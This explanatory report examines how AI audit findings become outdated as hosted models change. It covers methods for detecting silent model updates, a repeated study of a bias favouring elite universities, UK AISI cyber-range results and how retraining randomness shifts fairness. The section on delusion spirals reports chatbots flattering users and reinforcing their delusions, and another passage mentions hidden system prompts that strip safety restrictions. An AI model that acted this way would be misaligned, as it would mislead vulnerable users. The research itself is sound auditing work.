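| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date on record (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
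| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in only two cases, too few to establish a pattern. In both, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. A New York hiring audit can serve as evidence for a year, so even the full six months' notice would cover only half that period.

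Customers can't enforce most of these periods. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable or that the company would announce changes, and every one let the company change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60 days, for example, appear in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and a company can edit its documentation at any time. OpenAI's terms let customers leave if the company materially reduces the service's functionality, which is little help to those who need the old model. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

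Pinned versions offer some protection, and four of the six companies provide them. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model behind the name will stay the same, but that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Four companies also document aliases, and Mistral warns that people who use one may experience changes without notice.

Customers can miss product drift, as Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash shows. Google announced the redirect on 8 October 2026, exactly eight weeks after the older model's release. Because the old name still works, a customer's software would have kept running without an error message. Facchini found that Google disclosed the switch in its changelog but not in the model's responses, so anyone relying on an audit of gemini-3.7-flash had to read the changelog to learn that the audit no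 longer applied.

OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but the documents Facchini reviewed do not give dates for the individual changes. When Facchini found that gpt-4.1 showed a different pattern of bias after a year under the same dated name, he could not confirm the cause from any document. Outsiders need a way to detect changes like these by measuring the system itself.

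### Detecting a change from a single token

Outsiders can detect changes by rerunning a set of test questions at regular intervals. The DailyBench project did this four times a day for five models, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper method.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69. An outsider can learn more from these numbers than from the chosen token alone, because the probabilities can shift slightly even when the model would still choose the same token.

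The method works as follows:

1. Send the model a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Depending on the provider, the API returns figures for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request several times. The figures vary slightly between identical requests, because the servers process them alongside other users' requests and on different machines.
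3. Average the log probabilities of each token that appeared. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest figure in that response, since the true figure can't be higher.
4. Do the same in a later period and compare the averages.
5. Check whether ordinary variation could explain the difference.

The comparison in the fourth step uses the statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

where n is the number of different tokens seen, a₁(t) is the average log probability of token t in the first period, and a₂(t) is its average in the second. Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages are −0.20 and −1.80 in the first period and −0.35 and −1.50 in the second. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so S is 0.225.

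The last step is a permutation test. The auditor pools the responses from both periods, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups of the original sizes and recalculates S. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the shuffled groups should often differ as much as the real periods did. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an S at least as large as the real one. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.225, the p-value is 0.004, and the auditor can conclude that the two periods differ.

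To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open-weight models in 58 ways each. They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 512 examples, removed some of the weights, or added random noise. They then measured how well each detection method separated altered models from unaltered ones, using AUC. This is the chance that a comparison involving an altered model produces a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs below are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

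| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (compares answer texts) | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores don't prove that tracking is more accurate. But tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions did so only when one in sixteen was removed. LoRA, a common and resource-efficient form of fine-tuning, was hard to detect with any of the methods because it changes the weights much less.

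Providers can also make tracking harder. They could recognise the test prompt and treat it differently, although Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere. They can also refuse very short answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. It did not impose this minimum on its own API.

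### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months, sending each one a request every hour. An endpoint here is one model as one company serves it. Not every endpoint was available throughout, and the total came to 42.8 endpoint-years of observation.

Used alone, an hourly permutation test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would trigger about 438 alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The researchers therefore compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

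| Company | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
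| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

If changes occurred at random and at the same rate everywhere, an endpoint would have a probability of e^(−0.86), or about 42 per cent, of going a full year without one. More than half of the configurations tested in annual audits would therefore change before the next audit.

But the rate clearly differed between providers. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate, they would have produced about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3 per cent. At Fireworks' rate, an endpoint would have only an 11 per cent chance of going a year without a change. By the rule of three, OpenAI's record is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.43 changes a year, which would give an endpoint a 65 per cent chance of going a year without one. All these annual figures are extrapolations, because the average endpoint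 was observed for only about 12 weeks.

The sample is also unusual, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and many of those served open-weight models. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep an identical copy, but a customer who rents access to one still depends on the company that hosts it. The host can matter for a closed model too. One of the changes at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, affected OpenAI's gpt-4o, although OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes.

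The true number of changes could be higher or lower than 37. The strict rule would miss small changes, and the researchers had no independent record to check the alarms against. They asked four companies about some of the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The tracker would also have missed the incidents with Grok on X, because it sent its requests to xAI's API, where a faulty prompt in the X chatbot would not affect the answers. Auditors who want to detect such changes have to monitor the product that the public uses.

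### Methods that need only the answers

When an API returns no log probabilities, an auditor has to work with the text alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and count how many characters match, position by position. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as closely as answers from the same source do. The test statistic is the sum of the average similarities within each source, minus twice the average between them, so it should be close to zero for identical models.

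With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect alterations such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. It did worse in the experiment by Chauvin and colleagues, which included much smaller alterations.

Auditors can use this test to compare a service with its past behavior or with a trusted copy of the model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. An audit of the published weights would have been a poor guide to that service even if the service had never changed after launch. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the comparison, and all of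 its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

A provider that wanted to avoid detection could divert only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for this case. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from a genuine copy of the model. The auditor scores each answer by how likely its words are under the genuine model, then ranks the API's answer among the 100 others. If the API runs the same model, the ranks across all prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

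Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power across all the shares of requests that a provider might divert, from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts designed to remove safety restrictions, 0.39 to 0.64 for models with weights stored in 4 bits, and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. The test's false-alarm rate is 0.05, so it mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantization. It also requires a copy of the genuine model, so outsiders can't use it to check closed models such as GPT or Claude.

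Border-input tracking detects changes to a model without a copy of it or access to log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely token, and send each candidate prompt three times. If the answers differ, the prompt is on the border between two tokens. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one token appears every time. The auditor records how often each token appears and later checks whether those frequencies have shifted.

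In an enlarged version of the earlier experiment, with nine models, this approach reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers found usable prompts for 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that require extra reasoning tokens.

A separate trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4.7. The two studies also covered different endpoints and used different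 rules for what counted as a change, so the higher figure is not evidence that companies now change their models more often.

### Whether a detected change matters

All of these methods test whether two sets of outputs come from the same source, so they can't establish whether a difference affects anyone. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on a commercial service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21 per cent of trials.

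Larger differences in text tend to accompany larger differences in performance, but the relationship is loose. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the Llama models on programming tasks, the distance between their answers explained about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs produced very different text with similar accuracy, often because both were failing in different ways. Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any systematic change, since even a harmless one can prevent researchers from reproducing a result. That is a good reason to report a difference in text, but not to withdraw a finding about bias.

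A change can also matter to users without triggering an alarm. Suppose someone had tracked Claude Sonnet 4 by sending one request an hour while 0.8 per cent of requests were going to the wrong servers. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, there would have been only about an 18 per cent chance that any of a day's 24 requests was affected. A single unusual response would also have had little effect on the daily average. Even in the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the tracker would have sent only one request.

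Even when an alarm correctly signals that a system has changed, the auditor has to repeat the original test on the new configuration to learn whether a hiring tool's impact ratio has risen or a chatbot has become more likely to give dangerous advice. When the failure is rare, the repeat test can take thousands of cases, even if the change was easy to detect.

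## Which findings carry over to the next version

Repeating a whole audit after every update is expensive, so auditors want to know which earlier findings probably still hold. A class-level finding, which holds across many models of a kind, is more likely to hold for the next version than a version-level finding, which holds for one version, such as the exact size of a bias in one model. An auditor who tests a single version on a single day can't tell which kind a finding is.

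The most detailed evidence comes from Facchini, who ran the same fairness audit three times in 13 months and sent the models 248,400 requests in total.

### The same pitch from 36 founders

Each request told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. In half of the requests the founder had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and in the rest at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining the names and universities gave 216 founder profiles. Each model received every profile 25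 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. He tested six again on 18 and 19 October 2026, with five additional pitches.

The main result is the "elite premium", the extra money that founders from the three famous universities received. Facchini reports it as Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

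d = (average for group A − average for group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the amounts vary within the groups. In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, about 14 per cent of its average investment. Its amounts had a standard deviation of roughly €36,000, so d was 0.47. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would receive more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63 per cent of the time.

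Facchini chose the premium because it is large enough to track over time. He does not argue that it is unfair. A university is not a protected characteristic, and investors may have economic reasons to care about it.

### One model name, one year apart

Of the four models from 2025, only gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Both tests used the pinned version "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" and byte-identical prompt files, but the elite premium still fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model also gave founders with French names more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), and in 2026 that difference was gone. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain instead of the United States shrank by 60 and 79 per cent respectively.

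Facchini compared nine such effects. A joint test of all nine changes gave p = 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, an overall shift at least this large would appear about once in 200 attempts.

Facchini could not establish which of the nine effects had changed. Answers about the same name are not independent, and the 900 answers about French founders in each run came from only six names, so his stricter analysis uses the name as the unit. He also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a researcher makes several comparisons. With nine comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0056 to count as significant. The change for French names came closest, at 0.015, and the p-value for the change in the elite premium was 0.084. With so few names, the analysis had little chance of confirming a moderate change. For the origin groups, it could reliably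 detect only differences in d of at least about 0.26 to 0.35, even before the correction.

A repeat run five weeks later supports the view that something had changed during the year. The elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026, so it had dropped about ten times as much over the year as it moved over the five weeks. The French effect changed about four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. But the results for women, Latinx founders and Kurdish founders changed by similar amounts over both intervals, so those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

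Facchini's software also did not store the name of the model that answered in 2025, so the only evidence that it was gpt-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. He claims only that requests using that name returned something different in 2026, and does not claim to know why.

Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI when they tracked log probabilities, which is in some tension with this result. Their tracking covered an earlier and mostly different period, so the change could have come afterwards. They also chose not to flag small shifts, and a model could treat French founders differently without much effect on the first token it writes after the letter "x". Facchini's result may also be the one in 200 that arises by chance. Someone would have to run both methods on the same model over the same year to find out.

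### What the successors kept

Customers whose model disappears usually move to its successor, and many would like to take the old audit result with them. Facchini paired each of the four models from 2025 with the one its provider offered in September 2026, and added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. These are the elite premiums on the original pitch, given as d:

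| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI, gpt-5.6-sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google | 0.42 (gemini-2.0-flash) | 0.41 (gemini-3.7-flash) | 0.61 (gemini-3.8-flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (large-2411) | 0.51 (large-2512) | 0.57 (large-2512) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

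The premium was positive in all 16 runs. An auditor who had tested any one of these models could have predicted the direction of the effect in all the others. Female founders also received more than male founders in every run, although the difference was tiny for one of the older models (d = 0.07).

The size of the premium was much harder to predict. Joint tests like the one for gpt-4.1 showed that each successor differed from its predecessor across the nine effects. DeepSeek's models differed most, because the premium shifted from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. Based on the overall rates Facchini reports, the older model funded about 62 per cent of elite founders and 56 per cent of the others, while the newer one funded about 91 and 57 per cent. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only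 those amounts would have reported a big improvement, although the gap across all founders, counting a rejection as zero, had more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

Even the direction of a change can depend on the unit. Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured as d, but fell from €24,084 to €19,691 in euros. The newer model's amounts varied much less, so the smaller gap in euros was larger in standard deviations. From OpenAI's gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.6-sol, d fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, while the gap in euros almost doubled, from €12,966 to €24,987. A criterion that limits "the premium" has to state the unit, or the same update could count as both an improvement and a deterioration.

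That OpenAI pair is also the only one Facchini tested on the same day. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, he compared a 2025 result with a 2026 one, so anything else that changed during the year could have contributed to the difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, the change in the elite premium remained statistically significant for DeepSeek but not for OpenAI.

Some models were not even consistent over five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros nearly doubled, although its name and Facchini's settings had not changed. During the October run, the first five repetitions of the profiles took 48 minutes and the next 20 took only 18 minutes, so Anthropic's servers may have handled the two batches differently. The premium for gpt-5.6-sol fell by half, but it had also differed widely between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini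 repeated the test only once for each model, so he can't tell how much of this variation is normal.

### How general the premium is

The premium might have depended on the choice of pitch, so in October Facchini tried five more, including bookkeeping software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Across six models and six pitches, the premium was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol, which showed no premium at all for a company that makes energy-saving systems for commercial buildings. For each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest, depending on the pitch. All models received the pitches in the same order, so these differences could partly reflect when each pitch was run.

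This part of the study is the best test of Facchini's explanation because he wrote down the expected direction before collecting the data, though he did not register the plan publicly and later amended it once. He developed the rest of his theory after seeing the September 2025 and September 2026 data, which he had begun collecting for a different purpose. He therefore describes those comparisons as a check that the data fit the theory, not a test of it.

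Two things limit how far the finding generalizes. The 16 runs involved only ten different models, and even if those were a random sample of all language models, ten positive results out of ten would be consistent with up to 26 per cent of models having no premium. The ten models are also not independent of one another, since companies often train their models on much the same text. Reynolds warns that comparisons among related models are not independent replications.

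The prompt may also contribute to the effect. It included only the founder's name, pronouns and university. A model that had also seen the founder's work history might have given the university less weight. The six pitches described different products but all included the same amount of information about the founder, so the study can't show whether the premium would persist at an investment fund that gives its model full CVs.

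### An alias that reversed in two months

Facchini's effects changed in size but kept their direction, whereas *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT responds to delusional ideas, found a complete reversal. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar subjects. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. Graders then marked every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

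In August 2025, the model OpenAI served under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the model under that name showed roughly the reverse ratio. Anyone who relied on the August result would have been wrong about which kind of behaviour was more common in the October model.

However, the name was an alias. According to OpenAI's documentation, it points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind it was meant to change. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version stayed the same, which is true of the name but not necessarily of the model. The August figures also came from a separate run of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose creator, Sam Paech, is a co-author of the study. Some of the difference could therefore reflect how the two groups ran their tests. That is less likely to be the whole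 explanation, because the results for an older alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", were roughly the same in both months.

The reversal may also have been less extreme than the ratio suggests. An AI grader produced the figures for that comparison. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, they recorded about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour from GPT-5. But the two often disagreed, and there were only 14 conversations for each configuration.

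Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models in the ChatGPT website, where most people use them. The table gives the average total strength per reply, as graded by the research assistants:

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

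GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. GPT-5 seemed to do slightly better through the API, but with so few conversations, that difference could be due to chance. A correction calculated from GPT-4o would have been badly wrong for GPT-5, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to an API result to estimate what website users will see.

Flattery persisted in all four configurations. GPT-5 flattered users about half as much as GPT-4o did, but the graders still found nearly one instance per GPT-5 reply, and the model flattered users more than it pushed back. Like the elite premium, flattery carried over to the newer model, but the amount changed.

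### An early warning from GPT-4

Researchers had noticed changes like these much earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and the share of its programming answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took these drops as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

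The scoring made that conclusion doubtful. By June, GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52 to 70 per cent since the earlier version. In the mathematics test, the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. Its score of 51.1 per cent mostly reflects the fact that half of the numbers were composite. On composite numbers alone, it would have scored nearly 100 per cent. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected at the time that the study had shown a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability.

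The change in behaviour was still a problem for customers whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically. The claim that the model can write correct programs carried over from March to June, but the claim that its answers run without editing did not. If an auditor reports only a pass rate, readers cannot tell which of these claims it supports.

An overall score can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 per cent in the March version to 82.4 per cent in the June version, but 12.2 per cent of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers on particular conditions would have had to check them again.

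### Faults that companies fix after an audit

Sometimes a finding stops being true because a company acted on it. The Gender Shades audit of commercial face analysis measured how often products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs in 2018 and published the results a year later in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent for IBM and from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent for Face++.

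The follow-up audit also tested two companies that the first had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent. The original finding was therefore a better guide to these two products than to two of the three it was based on. It was out of date for Microsoft but still held for much of the commercial face analysis market.

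Public criticism probably contributed to the improvement, but Raji and Buolamwini couldn't test this by comparing the criticized companies with Amazon and Kairos. They had no earlier results for these two companies, which might also have improved from an even worse starting point. The companies named in the first audit also knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, so better scores on the same photographs don't prove an equal improvement on the photographs customers submit.

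### "Cannot do" findings

Audits of dangerous capabilities often find that a model can't yet do something, but such findings can become outdated very quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking test so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also appears in Facchini's study, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

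Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a reader who took the older model's failures as evidence about OpenAI's models in general would have been wrong within months.

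The models succeeded under test conditions that were in some ways easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave them extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. The result therefore concerns the abilities of the underlying models. Whether an ordinary customer could use those abilities depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI can change separately. Findings about the models' abilities and findings about the safeguards can therefore become outdated at different times.

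Results on the institute's earlier, easier network had already begun to improve in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of that simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, UK AISI reported. The next best model had completed 16 steps on average. A newer checkpoint of Mythos, meaning a later saved set of weights, then succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That increase could easily be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also succeeded in three of ten attempts on an industrial control network that no earlier model had completed.

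### Why some findings last longer

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring explains how long an audit result stays valid. This depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class, and whether the organisation accountable for the system controls changes to it. An investment fund that rents a model does not control those changes. If the model favours elite universities and nearly all other models do too, the bias will probably survive the next update, but the fund's evidence will describe a model it no longer uses. Facchini calls such evidence misanchored. If the fund ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the same audit would stay valid until the fund changed the system.

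The theory is useful because it separates how long a bias lasts from how long the evidence for it stays valid. But Facchini tested only one of the four combinations, class-wide properties in models that a provider controls. He also infers from the premium's repeated appearance that it belongs to the class. He explains that it recurs because models learn from similar text, which reflects investors' long-standing preference for famous universities. This is plausible, but none of his experiments tested it, for example by changing what a model learned from.

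The theory also gives little guidance on which properties belong to a class. The other cases suggest using what developers are trying to change as a guide. Companies compete to make models more capable, so a finding that a model can't break into a particular network is among the first to fail. A finding that it can will usually remain true of the next model, although new safeguards may keep customers from using the ability. Companies also try to remove faults that embarrass them, so a well-publicised failure may disappear from the product it was reported in but remain in competitors' products. A preference that comes from widely shared training data, and that no company has a strong reason to remove, is the most likely to survive. Even then, a developer may change it by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else.

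Details such as the exact size of an effect, the format of an answer or the stage at which a bias appears are much less likely to carry over. Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially likely to change when the result is close to the threshold. Suppose a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the gap between the groups grows by a fifth, from 0.17 to 0.204, the ratio falls to just under 0.80 and the tool fails. Facchini's elite premium for gpt-4.1 also changed by about a fifth in one year, though it fell. If a tool started with a ratio of 0.95, the same proportional growth in the gap would lower the ratio only to 0.94, and the tool would still pass.

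An auditor can test whether a finding carries over by using a chronological holdout, which Reynolds recommends. This means basing a prediction on earlier versions and checking it against a later one. The auditor would write down the expected direction of the bias, and perhaps a range for its size, before the next model appears. For instance, an auditor could have used Facchini's 2025 results to predict a positive premium between 0.2 and 0.5 for the next generation. The direction would have been right for all five models that were new in September 2026, but three of them had premiums above the range.

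## How retraining changes behaviour that was not its target

Even if the provider never releases a new model, a vendor may retrain its hiring tool on the same records, or fine-tune a chatbot on a few thousand of its own support conversations, and end up with weights that no auditor has tested. The vendor usually wants to change one thing, but a model doesn't have separate weights for each task. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the desired ones, and those same weights help produce its answers to every other question. If the training data doesn't cover those questions, nothing corrects the side effects.

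LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in most of the experiments below, can also change behaviour that was not its target. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A at rank 16 contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. But the model uses W + BA for every request, whatever the subject.

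### Training again on the same data

Retraining a model on the same data with the same method can still change its behaviour, because training involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, can determine the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different models.

Those models may be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. If two screening models each make the right decision for 90 per cent of applicants but err on different people, they disagree about 20 per cent of all applicants. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) warns that it can lead to inconsistent diagnoses and credit approvals. Group statistics can miss it entirely,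 since both models could advance the same share of women while choosing different women. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Cooper and colleagues showing that a finding of fairness between groups can mislead for this reason.

The gaps between groups can also change from one training run to the next. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict whether people had high incomes. They measured the gap between women and men by average odds, the average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. Overall performance was fairly stable, but the gap varied widely. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a study of image classification, found that accuracy for Asian faces varied about three times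 as much as overall accuracy, and that the choice of seed mattered more than any other training setting.

Ganesh and colleagues traced most of the variation to the order of the training examples. The gaps in two runs had an average correlation of 0.94 during training when the runs used the same order but different starting weights, and 0.04 when they used the same starting weights but different orders. The share of people whose predictions changed during training was almost twice as high among high-earning women, the smallest group in the data, as in any other group.

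The gap also varied as much within a single training run as between separate runs, even after accuracy had settled. An audit result therefore depends partly on when the developer stopped training. A developer could exploit this. Ganesh and colleagues showed that one extra pass through the data, in a suitable order, could widen or narrow the gap with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Six runs of a speech model

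*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) measured this variation in a more modern system. It fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognition model, six times on the same 460 hours of recorded books. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results mainly through the order of the recordings and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Turning dropout off removed only about a fifth of the variation in the main fairness measure.

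On held-out recordings of books from the same source, the six models' word error rates differed by no more than 0.04 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one over another. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the recorded books did worst.

Error rates for Black speakers, whom the model served worst, differed by up to 4.68 points between training runs. The usual 95 per cent interval, calculated from one model's answers, was only 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of test recordings, but not in training. A larger test set doesn't solve this. Increasing the set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the interval for one model nine times narrower, while the spread between models stayed almost the same. An audit of 12 million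 applications can likewise measure one version's impact ratio very precisely without showing how much the ratio would change if the vendor retrained the tool.

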